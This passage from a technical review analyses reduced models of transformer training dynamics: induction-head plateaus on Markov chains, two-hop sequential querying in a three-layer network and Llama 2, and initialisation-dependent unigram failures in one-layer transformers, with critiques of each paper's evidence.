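Here $\mathcal L_0$ is the loss on the plateau, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ is approximately $\log N + 0.58$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. Both terms push towards positive values.

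### The bias towards the previous state

The constant $F_1$ measures how likely a chain is to return to a state after two steps. If the next state tends to equal the previous one, a prediction from the first layer's average improves slightly when that layer attends more to the previous position. The exact definition is

$$F_1 = \Big\langle \sum_\mu (T^2)_{\mu\mu}\Big\rangle - 1$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over all chains. The entry $(T^2)_{\mu\mu}$ is the probability of being in state $\mu$ again two steps later. It adds up the probabilities of all two-step round trips:

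- A trip through another state uses two independent entries of $T$, each with mean 1/10. There are 90 such trips, and they contribute $90 \times 1/100 = 9/10$.
- Staying in the same state twice uses one entry squared. Its mean is 1/55, which is more than 1/100 because squaring gives extra weight to large entries. The ten states contribute 10/55, or 2/11.

Therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{9}{10} + \frac{2}{11} - 1 = \frac{9}{110} \approx 0.082$$

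which agrees with the general formula $(C-1)/(C^2+C)$ that Gibson and colleagues derive for these chains. Averaged over the ten states, the probability of returning after two steps is 10.8% instead of 10%. The whole excess comes from states that tend to repeat.

The push towards $p > 0$ therefore comes from a correlation that the finished induction head doesn't use. It acts mainly through the $w_B$ term, which disappears from the final solution.

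Replacing $T^2$ with $T^{d+1}$ in the same formula gives the bias towards looking $d$ steps back. With two states, the bias is 1/6 for $d = 1$, 0 for $d = 2$ and 1/15 for $d = 3$. Only odd distances get a positive bias, which matches the pattern Edelman and colleagues observed.

### The bias towards matching

The second bias comes from a trace of the previous state in the first layer's averages. Suppose B often follows A, and the current state is A. Positions that hold B are then more likely than others to have an A just before them. The first layer attends evenly, so its average at such a position contains slightly more A than usual. If the second layer attends more to positions with more A in their average, it retrieves B a little more often, and the prediction improves.

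At position $i$, the previous state makes up only $1/i$ of the average. The second layer gives each position a share of $1/N$, so the total effect is

$$\frac1N\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right) = \frac{H_N}{N}$$

Early positions matter most. In a sequence of 1,024 states, the first 32 account for more than half of the sum.

The constant $I$ measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one:

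$$I = \Big\langle \sum_\mu \pi_\mu^2\Big(\sum_\tau \frac{T_{\tau\mu}^2}{\pi_\tau} - 1\Big)\Big\rangle$$

where $\pi_\mu$ is the long-run frequency of state $\mu$. Gibson and colleagues prove that the inner bracket can't be negative, and it is zero only if the next state is independent of the current one. Their calculation also produces a second contribution whose sign they could not determine, but it was negligible in simulations.

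This sum explains why the plateau grows more slowly with sequence length than in the recall task of Muşat and colleagues, where only one label is correct and the gradient shrinks as $1/N^2$. In a Markov chain, states recur throughout the sequence, and every position adds some evidence.

### From a slight tilt to a cliff

With $w_B = w_C = \tfrac13$, the expanded loss gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \lambda(1+p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \lambda m + \frac{F_1}{3N}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{I H_N}{3N}$$

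Without the $F_1$ term, these are the linear equations that Zucchet and colleagues found for a single attention step, with $m$ in place of the output weights and $p$ in place of the attention gap.

If all ten states had the same long-run frequency, $I$ would equal $F_1$. Real chains deviate from this only moderately, so at $N = 1{,}024$ the matching strength $m$ starts out growing about seven times as fast as the previous-token strength $p$. Once $m$ exceeds roughly 0.3, it also contributes more to the growth of $p$ than the direct bias does. Removing the direct bias would delay $m = 1$ by only about 5%. Either bias alone is enough to select the right side of the saddle, but the matching bias mainly determines how fast the model learns.

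The equations also quantify the delay that the simpler solution is suspected of causing. On the plateau, the prediction is split among three identical averages, so the gradient on $m$ is multiplied by $w_C = \tfrac13$. If the whole prediction came from the second layer's retrieved states, $m$ would initially grow three times as fast.

To visualize the sudden drop, Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss across values of $m$ and $p$, using the best mixture weights for each pair. The loss is nearly flat around zero, with a slight downward slope towards positive values of both. When $m$ and $p$ reach about 1, it falls steeply to a second flat region, where the induction head is complete. The steep drop comes from the exponentials in softmax. At position 500, the previous state receives 0.2% of the first layer's attention when $p = 0$, 0.5% when $p = 1$, and about 50% when $p = 6.2$. Each increase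 also strengthens the gradient on $m$, so the last part of the rise is fast.

### Resampling one state

The theory attributes the early growth of $p$ to the correlation between the second-to-last state and the one to be predicted. Gibson and colleagues tested this by generating each sequence as usual, then replacing its second-to-last state with a new random draw. This removes the correlation but leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged.

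On both versions of the data, $m$ should grow in proportion to training time $t$. On the original data, $p$ should also grow in proportion to $t$ at first. On the altered data, $p$ should grow only through its coupling to $m$, which gives $p \approx m^2/2$, so it should grow in proportion to $t^2$. The SA-transformer followed both growth laws. On the altered data, $p$ mostly fluctuated until $m$ was large enough to drive its growth.

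This intervention test is unusually specific, because a rival model could reproduce the same plateau and drop without predicting that changing one state out of 1,024 turns linear growth into quadratic growth. But the test confirms only the origin of the weaker bias, which has little effect on when the drop occurs, and it uses the same network from which Gibson and colleagues derived the theory.

### How the plateau grows with sequence length

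Since $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $H_N/N$, the time until the drop should be proportional to $N/H_N$, or roughly $N/\log N$. For $N = 256$, $H_N$ is about 6.12 and $N/H_N$ is 41.8. For $N = 1{,}024$, they are 7.51 and 136.4. Quadrupling the sequence length therefore makes the plateau about 3.3 times as long.

Language models normally train on every position of a sequence at once, so they also learn from short contexts, where the bias is stronger. Averaging the rate over all context lengths up to $N$ gives a plateau duration proportional to $N/(\log N)^2$ for long sequences. The same fourfold increase in sequence length then makes the plateau last about 2.7 times as long.

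Gibson and colleagues confirmed the $N/\log N$ law in the SA-transformer. They also found it in a two-layer transformer trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, again with the loss computed only on the final prediction. This network was closer to a standard transformer, but it had relative positional biases and lacked the first MLP.

The measurements rule out the quadratic growth of the recall task, but they don't determine the exact form of the law. Between 256 and 1,024 states, $N/H_N$ grows almost exactly like $N^{0.85}$, so a power law with that exponent would fit about as well.

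### Optimisers and position encodings that break the law

In an appendix, Gibson and colleagues trained a larger network that restores more of the transformer. It learns its embeddings, its query, key and value matrices, and a final MLP with two hidden layers. It still has no layer normalisation and no MLP between the attention layers, and it keeps the original states separate from the first layer's output. They used three random seeds for each setting and batches of 64 sequences.

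| Position encoding | Optimiser | Loss on | Effect of sequence length on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative bias | Stochastic gradient descent | Final prediction | Consistent with $N/\log N$ |
| Relative bias | Stochastic gradient descent | All positions | Consistent with $N/(\log N)^2$ |
| Relative bias | AdamW | Final prediction | Plateau still depends on $N$ |
| Relative bias | AdamW | All positions | Plateau roughly constant |
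| Rotary | AdamW | Either | Predicted scaling fails |

The two confirmed cases involve fitted curves with a free offset and a free scale, so they test only the shape of the growth.

The plateau stays constant under AdamW because the optimiser divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If longer sequences make all gradients smaller by the same factor, this factor cancels, and the weights move at the same speed. When the loss covers only the final prediction, each batch contains far fewer predictions, and Gibson and colleagues attribute the remaining dependence on $N$ to sampling noise. Zucchet and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect with Adam.

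The law fails with rotary encoding for a different reason. A relative bias gives the network a separate parameter for "one position back", which is the $p$ of the theory. With rotary encoding, the network has no such parameter and must build previous-token attention from the same query and key weights that compare content. The theory doesn't describe how these two uses of the weights interact. Gibson and colleagues tested rotary encoding only with AdamW, so it is unknown whether the law would hold with rotary encoding and plain gradient descent.

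The full network that the reduction starts from combines rotary encoding, AdamW and a loss on all positions, and also has layer normalisation and both MLPs. The reduced model's formula for the length of the plateau therefore applies only to simpler versions of that network, though the model still explains what kind of circuit forms in the full network and why it forms abruptly.

How well the SA-transformer matches the larger network also depends on the initial weights. In the larger network, $m$ is a product of five matrices, counting the embedding matrix twice. Its growth rate contains a factor that depends on the scale of these matrices but not directly on $N$, so the scaling law can hold even though the absolute times change. When Gibson and colleagues started the matrices at a large scale, $m$ still grew linearly but much faster, and its effect on $p$ was no longer negligible. The previous-token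 strength then had a quadratic part on both the original and the resampled data, which blurred the contrast between $t$ and $t^2$ growth. With a small initial scale, neither parameter followed the simple growth laws. The SA-transformer treats the whole product as one number, so it avoids the delay that usually occurs when a product's factors start small.

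## Three parameters for two-hop reasoning

An induction head looks up one item in the context, but some questions need a second lookup that starts from the result of the first. In a text where Ada is Bea's mother and Bea is Cleo's mother, a reader looking for Ada's granddaughter has to find Bea first and then Cleo. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a small transformer on an abstract version of this task and modelled its training with three parameters.

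In the task, a chain consists of two pairs of tokens, A B and B C. A is the source, B the bridge and C the end. Each sequence contains five chains and then repeats one source as a query, and the network has to output the end of that chain. The other four chains are distractors. Pairs from different chains can be interleaved, but within a chain A B always comes before B C. Each sequence assigns the tokens anew from a vocabulary of 30, so the network can't memorise any chain. With a start token, the query and the answer, a sequence has 23 tokens.

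The full network has three layers with one attention head each, plus MLPs and layer normalisation. Guo and colleagues trained it with Adam for 10,000 steps on 512 new sequences per step. Skipping all the MLPs barely changed accuracy early or late in training, so they analysed only the attention heads.

### Guessing among five ends

By about step 400, the network had learned to recognise end tokens but not to choose between them. It gave the correct end about the same probability as each of the other four. Dividing all the probability equally among the five ends lowers the loss from $\log 30 \approx 3.40$ to $\log 5 \approx 1.61$.

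Recognising an end takes some work, because bridges and ends both occur as the second token of a pair. A bridge differs only in that it also occurs as the first token of another pair. Guo and colleagues found that the network uses this difference as follows:

1. In layer 2, each second token attends equally to all earlier first tokens and stores a mixture of them.
2. In layer 3, the query attends equally to all second tokens.
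3. Each second token retrieved in this way raises its own score in the output and lowers the scores of the first tokens stored with it.

In the sequence A B D E B C E F, suppose the second token of each pair adds 10 to its own score and subtracts 10 from the score of every first token before it. Only the two ends, C and F, then have positive totals, and they tie at 10. E has 0, B has −10, and the sources A and D have −40 and −30.

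To check this account, Guo and colleagues applied the network's output matrix directly to the vectors that layer 3 retrieves from end tokens. The resulting scores show how much an end token promotes or suppresses each possible answer.

| Training step | The end itself | Bridges before it | Bridges after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 7.14 | −1.55 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 11.50 | −4.80 | −0.05 |

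The end suppresses only bridges that came before it, so the suppression depends on context rather than on a fixed association between tokens. The suppression was stronger at step 2,000 than at step 400, although the network had learned to choose the right end long before step 2,000. Part of the guessing mechanism therefore seems to have remained.

The paper is inconsistent about the first layer. According to the main text, each second token copies the token before it in both the early and the final mechanism, but the appendix describes the first layer's attention at step 400 as uniform over all earlier tokens. This matters for the reduction because, if the copying was already in place at step 400, the network learned a part of the final mechanism during the guessing phase.

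### Two lookups in a row

The network switched abruptly to a different mechanism at around step 800, and its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Guo and colleagues call the new mechanism sequential querying. For the query A, it works like this:

1. In layer 1, each second token attends to the token before it and stores it. B now carries a record of A, and C carries a record of B.
2. In layer 2, the query finds the position that carries a record of A and copies the token there, which is B.
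3. In layer 3, the query uses B to find the position that carries a record of B, and copies C into the output.

Theorists had earlier proposed another solution, which Guo and colleagues call the double induction head. It differs in layer 2, where the end token C uses its record of B to find the earlier B and copies the A stored there. The query A can then match C directly in layer 3. Joining links this way takes fewer layers for long chains, since the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of hops, whereas sequential querying needs one layer per hop plus one for the copying. With two hops, three layers are enough for either solution. The attention patterns at step 10,000 clearly showed sequential querying.

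### The reduced model

Guo and colleagues followed Reddy's method and described only the final mechanism, with one parameter per layer. The previous-token strength $p$ controls the copying in layer 1. The matching strengths $m_1$ and $m_2$ control the lookups in layers 2 and 3. The reduction rests on several simplifications:

- The vectors of different tokens are orthogonal, and each layer stores what it retrieves in a separate part of the residual stream.
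- In each lookup, only the correct position gets a score above zero.
- Only the correct end contributes to the output, with a fixed readout strength $r = 30$.

The three attention shares are then

$$a = \frac{e^p}{e^p+N}, \qquad b = \frac{e^{m_1 a}}{e^{m_1 a}+2N}, \qquad c = \frac{e^{m_2 ab}}{e^{m_2 ab}+2N}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\log\frac{e^{rc}}{e^{rc}+V}$$

The share $a$ measures how much of the preceding token each position stores. The query's score for the bridge is $m_1a$ because the query is compared with a record of strength $a$. After layer 2, the query holds the bridge with strength $b$ and the end holds a record of the bridge with strength $a$, so the score in layer 3 contains the product $ab$.

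The vocabulary size is $V = 30$. The paper gives $N = 23$ as the sequence length, but in its formulas the number of positions is $2N$, which would make $N$ about half as large. The figures below use $N = 23$.

With all three parameters at zero, $a = 1/24$ and $b = c = 1/47$. The correct answer then has a score of $30/47 \approx 0.64$, a probability of 5.9% and a loss of 2.82. Guo and colleagues describe this as close to a uniform guess, which would have a loss of 3.40. The loss is lower than that because the formula gives the correct answer a small positive score and every other token a score of zero, whereas a real head with uniform attention would retrieve the other tokens just as strongly.

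If all three parameters equal 5, then $a = 0.87$, $b = 0.62$ and $c = 0.24$, and the loss is only 0.02. Most of the drop in loss happens within a narrow range of parameter values because the softmax functions are nested. The loss is still 2.75 when the parameters are all 3, and 2.20 when they are all 4. The correct answer reaches a probability of one half when $c$ is only 0.11, because the readout multiplies $c$ by 30.

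### Which parameter moves first

Guo and colleagues trained the three parameters by gradient descent and described their rise as synchronised. The gradients reveal a more specific order. With $q$ for the total probability of wrong answers, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dm_2}{dt} = G\,ab, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = G\,m_2\,a(1-a)\,b\,\bigl[1+m_1a(1-b)\bigr], \qquad \frac{dm_1}{dt} = G\,m_2\,a^2b(1-b)$$

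$$G = r\,q\,c(1-c)$$

If training starts at zero, only $m_2$ can change at first, because the rates of change of the other two parameters contain it as a factor. Learning therefore begins near the output, as in the models of the induction head. The previous-token strength grows next, initially more than 20 times as fast as $m_1$. Unlike in the induction head, it can grow before the lookup in the next layer forms, because the copying in layer 1 also supplies the record at the end token and so can improve the lookup in layer 3 while layer 2 still attends evenly.

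Solving the equations from zero gives $m_2 = 3$, $p \approx 3.6$ and $m_1 \approx 1.2$ after about 2,590 units of time, with the loss still at 2.77. The loss then falls below 0.1 within only about 20 more units.

### The same drop without the early improvement

The reduced model's loss stayed level for about 1,000 steps and then fell abruptly. The full network had made partial progress by the same point in its training.

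| | Full network | Three-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.0003 | Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 |
| Readout | Learned during training | Fixed at 30 |
| Early training | Learns to guess among the five ends by about step 400 | Loss almost unchanged |
| Abrupt drop | Around step 800 | Around step 1,000 |

The similar step counts are not evidence for the model, because the optimisers and learning rates differ and Guo and colleagues do not state where the three parameters started. If the parameters started at zero, the drop would take about 26,000 steps at their learning rate with $N = 23$, or about 3,900 if $2N = 23$. Their simulation therefore probably started from positive values or used a smaller $N$.

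The timing also depends on the choice of readout. If $r$ were 7.14, the end token's score for itself at step 400, instead of 30, the parameters would initially grow about four times more slowly. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the full network normalises its vectors before the readout, but Guo and colleagues don't derive 30 from the trained network either.

### Removing a mechanism to find a cause

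Guo and colleagues used the reduced model to test their claims that the guessing mechanism causes the slow phase before step 400 and that sequential querying causes the drop at around step 800. If so, a model without the guessing mechanism should lose the slow phase but keep the drop. They concluded that the simulation confirmed both claims.

The simulation shows that three nested attention steps are enough to produce an abrupt drop through sequential querying alone, without an earlier guessing phase. The full network's training curve is not enough to establish this, because it is also compatible with guessing being a necessary first stage.

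The first claim gets much less support. By "slow phase" Guo and colleagues mean the gradual early improvement. The reduced model's equations rule out this improvement, because its output contains a score for the correct end but none for the other ends, and so can't represent a guess among five. The wait before the drop still occurs in the reduced model, so guessing can't be the only reason the full network needs hundreds of steps to find the correct solution.

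The reduction removes the learning of the readout as well as the guessing mechanism. In the full network, the score of an end token for itself grew from 0.01 to 7.14 in the first 400 steps, so the network was learning its readout. The reduced model has a strong readout from the start. In Reddy's equations, the growth of the readout produces the early improvement, so holding the readout fixed could flatten the early loss curve even in a model that could represent guessing. A simulation that removes both guessing and readout learning can't separate their effects.

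The problem with the second claim is different: the simulation can't distinguish sequential querying from a double induction head. We can describe the double induction head with the same simplifications. In layer 2, the end compares its record of the bridge, which has strength $a$, with the earlier bridge, so the score is $m_1a$. It then copies the record of the source stored there, which reaches it with strength $ab$. In layer 3, the query compares itself with this record, so the score is $m_2ab$. These formulas are the same as those for sequential querying, so they produce the same loss curve. The simulation therefore supports a chain of three dependent steps, but only the full network's attention patterns identify the circuit that carries them out.

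For the same reason, the reduced model can't explain why the transformer learns sequential querying rather than the double induction head, although Guo and colleagues list this question among their reasons for studying it. To explain this, a model would need separate parameters for each circuit, so that the two could compete.

It also cannot determine whether guessing speeds up or delays the final mechanism. Guessing could help by training the readout and perhaps the copying in layer 1. It could also interfere by making the query in layer 3 attend to all second tokens, when sequential querying needs that query to attend to only one. Both happened in the three-layer network of Musat and colleagues, which needed only one lookup. Circuits that shared the first-layer head seemed to cooperate, while circuits that needed the same layers for different purposes competed. A sharp boundary separated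 the initial weights that favoured each competing circuit.

An experiment on the full network could settle this. One could block layer 2's attention to earlier first tokens, which the network uses for guessing, and see whether the drop comes earlier or later. One could also change the data so that recognising the ends gives no advantage. A similar change sped up learning in the Markov chain experiments of Edelman and colleagues. Guo and colleagues did not run such an experiment, so their only evidence about learning without the mechanism comes from a model they built without it.

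### Tests on Llama 2

The small transformer may explain a weakness of larger models. Guo and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on short texts about family relations, geography, biology and time zones. Most texts about places and species used invented names to limit the influence of real-world knowledge. Each question was an unfinished sentence, such as one about the family a species belongs to, and the researchers measured the probability of the correct next token.

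With one chain in the text, the model usually found the answer. Adding a single distracting chain halved the probability of the correct end in all four subject areas. With more chains, the correct end had about the same probability as the average distracting end. This pattern resembles the small transformer at step 400. A correct answer to a text with only one chain is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because a model that merely picks an end token will always be right on such a text.

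With one distractor, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B behaved much like Llama 2. With more distractors, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the correct end a higher probability, while OLMo gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are close to the abrupt transition. But their comparison is between finished models that differ in data and training, so it does not show how any one model changes as it learns.

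All of these models are now old, and their results may not hold for current ones. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports large differences between model generations on a related task, in which a model must combine two facts from memory without writing the intermediate step. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of these questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. This task doesn't test the small transformer's circuit, because that circuit finds both facts in the context.

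Guo and colleagues also derived a prediction from the small transformer. Sequential querying works for any number of distractors, so a language model that learns it from texts with one distractor should also handle more. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 prompts, each with one target chain and one distracting chain, for 1,000 steps with four prompts per step. The fine-tuned model gave the correct end a high probability even in texts with five chains.

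This prediction was successful on data that Llama 2 was not fine-tuned on, which suggests that Llama 2 learned a general method for following the right chain and not a trick that works only for two chains. However, the double induction head, or any other method that follows the links, would generalise in the same way. Guo and colleagues traced the attention heads of the small transformer but not those of Llama 2, so Llama 2's behaviour is consistent with sequential querying but does not show that it uses this method.

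The experiment also does not test the three-parameter equations, which contain no distracting answers and do not predict how accuracy changes with the number of chains. Guo and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning would cause an abrupt transition in Llama 2, but they report its performance only before and after fine-tuning. A gradual improvement over the 1,000 steps would have produced the same two measurements.

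## Predicting failed training from the initial weights

Most of the reduced models so far describe when a network learns its task, assuming that it eventually does. Reddy's equations predict that training can fail on some data, but not which runs will fail. In *Local to Global*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) studied which runs fail for a one-layer transformer. Their reduced model has two parameters, whose starting values determine whether training finds the best solution or stops at a worse one, with no competing circuit involved.

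### One chain with two states

The data come from a two-state Markov chain that switches from 0 to 1 with probability $p$ and from 1 to 0 with probability $q$. Unlike in the experiments of Gibson and colleagues, all sequences come from the same chain, so the network can store $p$ and $q$ in its weights. It then needs only the current state to make the best prediction, so one layer is enough and attention is unnecessary.

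The bigram solution uses the current state, giving state 1 a probability of $p$ after a 0 and $1-q$ after a 1. The unigram solution ignores the current state and gives state 1 a probability equal to its long-run frequency, $\pi_1 = p/(p+q)$. If $p+q$ is below 1, the chain tends to stay in its current state, and if $p+q$ is above 1, it tends to alternate. At exactly 1, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and the two solutions coincide.

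Makkuva and colleagues used $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$ as their example of an alternating chain. With $\pi_0 = 1-\pi_1$ and $h(x) = -x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x)$, the losses of the two solutions are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{unigram}} = h(\pi_1) \approx 0.666, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{bigram}} = \pi_0 h(p) + \pi_1 h(q) \approx 0.619$$

An even guess gives a loss of 0.693. A network at the unigram solution does better than that, and its loss is within 8% of the lowest possible. Accuracy doesn't reveal the failure either. State 0 is at least as likely as state 1 whatever the current state is, so both solutions can always guess 0 and be right 61.5% of the time. They differ only in their predicted probabilities. After a 1, the unigram solution gives another 1 a probability of 38%, while the true probability is 20%.

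### From rank-one matrices to two numbers

The full network has one attention layer and an MLP with $4d$ hidden units, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The hidden units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The network also uses weight tying, so the vector that represents a state in the input is also used to compute the prediction from the output. With $d = 8$ and sequences of 1,024 states, the network has about 9,000 weights, most of them in the position vectors.

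The reduction relies on a pattern in trained weights, which Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues reported in *Attention with Markov* (2024). They trained five networks with $d = 4$ on a persistent chain, $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, and found the same structure each time:

- The entries of the embedding vector, which separates state 1 from state 0, all had the same size and differed only in sign.
- The position vectors were nearly identical at every position and pointed in the opposite direction to the embedding.
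- The MLP matrices were nearly rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of a single vector, and the second matrix was the transpose of the first.
- Attention contributed only about 1% of the length of the resulting vector.

They then put the average values from the five runs into a formula with this structure. It gave state 1 a probability of 0.199 after a 0 and 0.694 after a 1, close to the true values of 0.2 and 0.7.

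*Local to Global* turns this structure into a model with an embedding strength $e$ and an MLP strength $w$. Let $\alpha$ be a fixed vector of length one. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding is $e\alpha$ and every position vector is $-\tfrac{e}{2}\alpha$. State 1 therefore enters as $+\tfrac{e}{2}\alpha$ and state 0 as $-\tfrac{e}{2}\alpha$.
2. Attention contributes nothing. The MLP adds $2w|w|e\,\alpha$ if the state is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A positive $w$ reinforces the embedding, and a negative $w$ opposes it.
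3. Because of weight tying, the output layer multiplies the component along $\alpha$ by $e$ again and adds a bias $b$.

The resulting logit for state 1, when the current state is $x$, is

$$z(x) = c + s\,x, \qquad s = e^2(1+2w|w|), \qquad c = b - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

The number $s$ measures how the prediction changes with the current state. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\pi_0\big[p\log\sigma(c) + (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(c))\big] - \pi_1\big[(1-q)\log\sigma(c+s) + q\log(1-\sigma(c+s))\big]$$

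Makkuva and colleagues always give $b$ its best value for the current $e$ and $w$, which leaves two variables.

The reduced model gives all hidden units the same sign, whereas in the trained networks about 5 of the 16 units had one sign and 11 the other. This doesn't affect the loss, because the split only shifts both logits by the same amount and the bias can absorb the shift. The assumption that position vectors are half as strong as the embeddings is less exact. In the five runs, their strength averaged 0.154, while half the embedding strength was 0.181.

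### Why alternation is harder to learn

The bigram solution requires $\sigma(c) = p$ and $\sigma(c+s) = 1-q$, so

$$s^* = \log\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}$$

The value of $s^*$ is 2.23 for the persistent chain and −1.39 for the alternating chain. The direct path from input to output uses the same vector twice, and $e^2$ can't be negative, so this path can only push the prediction toward the current state continuing. The network can predict alternation only if the MLP reverses this effect, which requires $1+2w|w| < 0$, or $w < -1/\sqrt2 \approx -0.707$.

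The stationary points, where the gradient is zero, fall into two groups. All points with $s = s^*$ are bigram solutions and have the lowest loss. All points with $e = 0$ are unigram solutions, because a network without an embedding can't distinguish the states. For an alternating chain, the unigram points with $w > -0.707$ are local minima, where small changes to $e$ raise the loss, and those with $w < -0.707$ are local maxima. For a persistent chain, the minima and maxima are swapped. The point $e = 0$, $w = -0.707$ is a saddle for both chains.

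### Which starting points succeed

Gradient flow on the reduced loss gives

$$\frac{de}{dt} = 2g\,(1+2w|w|)\,e, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 4g\,e^2|w|, \qquad g = -\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s}$$

The factor $g$ is negative while $s$ is above its target. For the alternating chain, $g$ is about −0.071 at $s = 0$. If training starts with small $e$ and $w$, the embedding strength shrinks roughly as $\exp(-0.142t)$, halving about every five units of time. The gradient on $w$ fades even faster because it contains $e^2$. The embedding vanishes before the MLP can learn to reverse the prediction.

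Dividing one equation by the other eliminates $g$ and leaves a quantity that stays constant throughout training:

$$\mathcal E = e^2 - w^2 - \operatorname{sign}(w)\log|w|$$

Each run therefore moves along a fixed curve, and Makkuva and colleagues could determine where it ends from where it starts. The curves through the saddle form the border between success and failure. For negative $w$, the border is at

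$$|e| = B(w) = \sqrt{w^2 - \log|w| - 0.847}$$

Apart from starting points exactly on the border or with $e = 0$, the outcomes are:

| Starting point | Alternating chain ($p+q>1$) | Persistent chain ($p+q<1$) |
|---|---|---|
| $w \ge 0$ | Unigram | Bigram |
| $-0.707 < w < 0$ and $\lvert e\rvert < B(w)$ | Unigram | Bigram |
| $w < -0.707$ and $\lvert e\rvert < B(w)$ | Bigram | Unigram |
| $w < 0$ and $\lvert e\rvert > B(w)$ | Bigram | Bigram |

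The border does not depend on $p$ and $q$. It is at $|e| = 0.31$ for $w = -0.5$ and at 1.21 for $w = -0.1$, so a start near zero is far inside the region where training fails on an alternating chain. Training from the same start succeeds on a persistent chain. This explains why the earlier experiments ended at the unigram solution only on alternating chains, although the reduced model has bad local minima for both kinds of chain.

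On the alternating chain, with an initial embedding strength of $e = 0.5$, a model that starts at $w = -0.3$, where the border is at $e = 0.67$, ends at $e = 0$ and $w \approx -0.42$. A model that starts at $w = -1$ ends at $e \approx 0.79$ and $w \approx -1.27$, where $s$ is −1.39 as required.

Runs that start just above the border eventually succeed, but they can look like failures for a long time. If $w$ starts between −0.707 and 0, the embedding strength first shrinks to $\sqrt{e_0^2 - B(w_0)^2}$, where $e_0$ and $w_0$ are the starting values. At that moment $s = 0$ and the loss equals the unigram loss. The time spent near the saddle is roughly inversely proportional to this minimum embedding strength. The loss plateaus at 0.666 before dropping, and during the plateau the curve is practically indistinguishable from a failed run's.

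### The test on the full network

Makkuva and colleagues then trained the unrestricted one-layer transformer on the alternating chain from two kinds of starting weights. For the standard start, they drew all weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. For the alternative, which they chose with the help of the reduced model, they set every coordinate of the embedding to 0.5, every entry of the first MLP matrix to 1 and every entry of the second to −1. The average test loss settled at the unigram value with the standard start but reached the bigram value with the alternative.

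Makkuva and colleagues generally trained for 8,000 steps with AdamW, using a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 16 or 50, sequences of 512 to 2,048 states and widths from 4 to 64. They repeated experiments three or five times, but they don't say which number applies to this comparison or how many individual runs failed.

The result confirms the reduced model's most important prediction, that small random initial weights lead to the wrong solution. The weights of failed networks are also close to its predictions. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva and colleagues examined a network that had failed on the same chain. Its embedding vector had length 0.01, where the reduced model predicts zero, and its bias was about −0.4, where the model predicts $\log(p/q) \approx -0.47$.

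This comparison, though, is only a coarse test of whether the theory predicts outcomes. One start is deep inside the failing region, and the other already has the rank-one form and opposing signs that the solution needs. Many other theories would also predict that a start resembling the solution does better. One could test the border itself by comparing embedding strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 at $w = -0.5$, which should lead to different solutions. Makkuva and colleagues report no such experiment. Because AdamW rescales each gradient, $\mathcal E$ need not stay constant, and the border may lie elsewhere.

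They recommend starting in the region in the table's last row because it works for both kinds of chain. But their experiment covers only the alternating kind, and their starting values may not lie in that region. If every entry of the MLP matrices is 1 or −1, a network with $d = 4$ starts at $e = 1$ and $w = -4$. The border there is at 3.7, so the reduced model would predict failure on a persistent chain.

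### Whether the weights stay rank one

Two further experiments tested the assumption about the form of the weights. In the first, Makkuva and colleagues trained a network with $d = 8$ on the persistent chain, starting from Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.001 and running stochastic gradient descent for 800 steps with batches of 16. The value matrix and the first MLP matrix became approximately rank one, and both shared a direction with the embedding. They report the same for the other matrices and for all values of $p$ and $q$.

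In the second experiment, they started with random rank-one matrices and an embedding whose entries had equal size, then trained all weights without constraints. The matrices still stayed rank one. This is an observation, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved their result for the induction head.

Rank-one matrices alone do not justify the two-number model's assumptions. A network can have them even if its two MLP matrices differ in scale or its position vectors move independently of the embedding. For alternating chains, the model also needs the second MLP matrix to be the negative transpose of the first. This rule comes from a solution that the researchers constructed by hand in the earlier paper, not from trained weights.

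The assumption affects training as well as the final solution. In the reduced equations, $w$ can never change sign, because its gradient contains $|w|$. The full network has separate weights for the two MLP matrices, so one can change sign while the other is nonzero. A run that starts with positive $w$ may therefore be less likely to fail than the table suggests. The prediction for very small weights is more reliable, because it depends mainly on the embedding shrinking before anything else has time to change.

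Makkuva and colleagues also analysed a version with a third parameter, the attention strength $a$. They replaced softmax with linear attention, so the head only rescales the current state and $s$ becomes $e^2(1+ae^2)(1+2w|w|)$. They proved that training this version always converges to a stationary point, but they couldn't derive the starting regions. They only conjectured, based on simulations and an informal argument, that small random initial weights lead to the unigram solution on alternating chains.

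### Weight tying and depth

Without weight tying, the output layer has its own vector. In the reduced model, $e^2$ then becomes a product $ue$, where $u$ is the output strength, and this product can be negative. Near zero, the loss for the alternating chain is approximately

$$\mathcal L \approx 0.666 + 0.071\,u\,e$$

which falls when $u$ and $e$ have opposite signs. The unigram solution is now a saddle, much like the one in the two-parameter example $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. Weight tying forces $u = e$, which confines training to the line on which both numbers shrink to zero.

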